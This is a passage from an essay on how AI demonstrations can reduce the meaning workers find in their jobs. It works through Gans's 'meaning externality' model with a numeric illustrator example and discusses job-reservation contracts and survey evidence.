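These rules could keep a person in her job without preserving what she values about it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who get meaning from producing something useful and from knowing that it depended on them. In the model, a machine that could do the task weakens the second source of meaning but not the first, even if the firm never uses the machine.

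In the model described in SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a worker compares her output with a "perceived fallback", the value she believes would exist if she hadn't done the work. A convincing demonstration of a machine raises the fallback, so she credits herself with less.

In an example with invented numbers, an illustrator makes a drawing worth 100 to her firm. Without her, a less skilled colleague would make one worth 40, so she counts her contribution as 60. Each point of contribution gives her half a point of satisfaction, and the more satisfaction she gets, the lower the wage she will accept. Then a developer demonstrates a machine that makes drawings worth 90 and costs 60 to run.

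| | Before the demonstration | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of her drawing | 100 | 100 |
| Value she expects without her | 40 | 90 |
| Her own contribution | 60 | 10 |
| Her satisfaction | 30 | 5 |
| Wage that makes the job worthwhile (80 minus satisfaction) | 50 | 75 |
| Firm's gain from employing her | 50 | 25 |
| Firm's gain from the machine, before any license fee | 30 | 30 |

Her drawing hasn't changed, but she now needs a wage of 75 to be as well off as before. If the firm pays that wage, it bears the loss. If it raises her wage only to 60 and she can't easily leave, she bears 15 of the 25 points. Neither loss would appear in statistics on employment and output.

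If her wage rises to 75, the firm gains more from the machine than from her and would pay the developer up to 5 for a license. Before the demonstration, it would have paid nothing. The developer can therefore make money because its demonstration made human work less attractive, even though the total gain falls from 50 to 30. Gans calls this harm a "meaning externality". Publicity alone can cause it, since a more persuasive demonstration of the same machine lowers the value of human work without improving any drawings.

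Suppose a contract reserves drawing for people. If it takes effect after the developer demonstrates the machine, the illustrator keeps her job, but her satisfaction stays at 5 and the total gain is 25, less than the machine would have produced. If it takes effect before, the developer can't sell the machine to her firm and has no reason to demonstrate it there, so the gain stays at 50. In this example, then, a reservation preserves meaning only by discouraging the demonstration. That is unlikely to work for general-purpose AI, because companies promote it to the whole world, and a therapist in Illinois can still watch a chatbot comfort someone.

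A reservation might also help by changing what people compare themselves with. The therapist may think that a machine could have held the session, or that, because the law rules out the machine, her client would otherwise have waited months for another therapist. In the second case, her perceived fallback is low again and her work regains most of its meaning. A survey of therapists in Illinois and in states without such a law could show which comparison they make.

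Some evidence supports the first step of Gans's argument. In the slogan experiment that Brookings described, labeling work as AI-made was enough to make a task feel slightly less meaningful. SmarterArticles also cites a 2024 study by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev across 20 European countries, in which the average 389% rise in robot use between 2005 and 2020 corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness. That loss is small, and the study concerned robots that employers had already installed, so it doesn't test the effect of a demonstration alone.

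Gans acknowledges that his calculation also counts satisfaction that rests on a false belief. A therapist may take pride in thinking that nothing else could help her clients. If a truthful demonstration proves her wrong, she loses some satisfaction, but clients who can't get an appointment may gain much more. It would be hard to justify hiding an effective treatment from them to protect her sense of purpose.

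Higher pay can compensate a worker for lost meaning but can't restore it. Similarly, in the model of job loss in *What is Work For?* (2026), replacing lost wages fully compensates people who worked mainly for money, but leaves others without the interest, community or status their work gave them. SmarterArticles reports a survey of 8,234 adults in four countries in which one in five workers would have refused to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

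The screenwriter with the AI draft faces a similar problem. Her contract guarantees her a first writer's fee, which is enough if she writes mainly for the money. If she became a writer to invent stories, she would also need a clause that lets her set the draft aside and invent the robbery plot herself.
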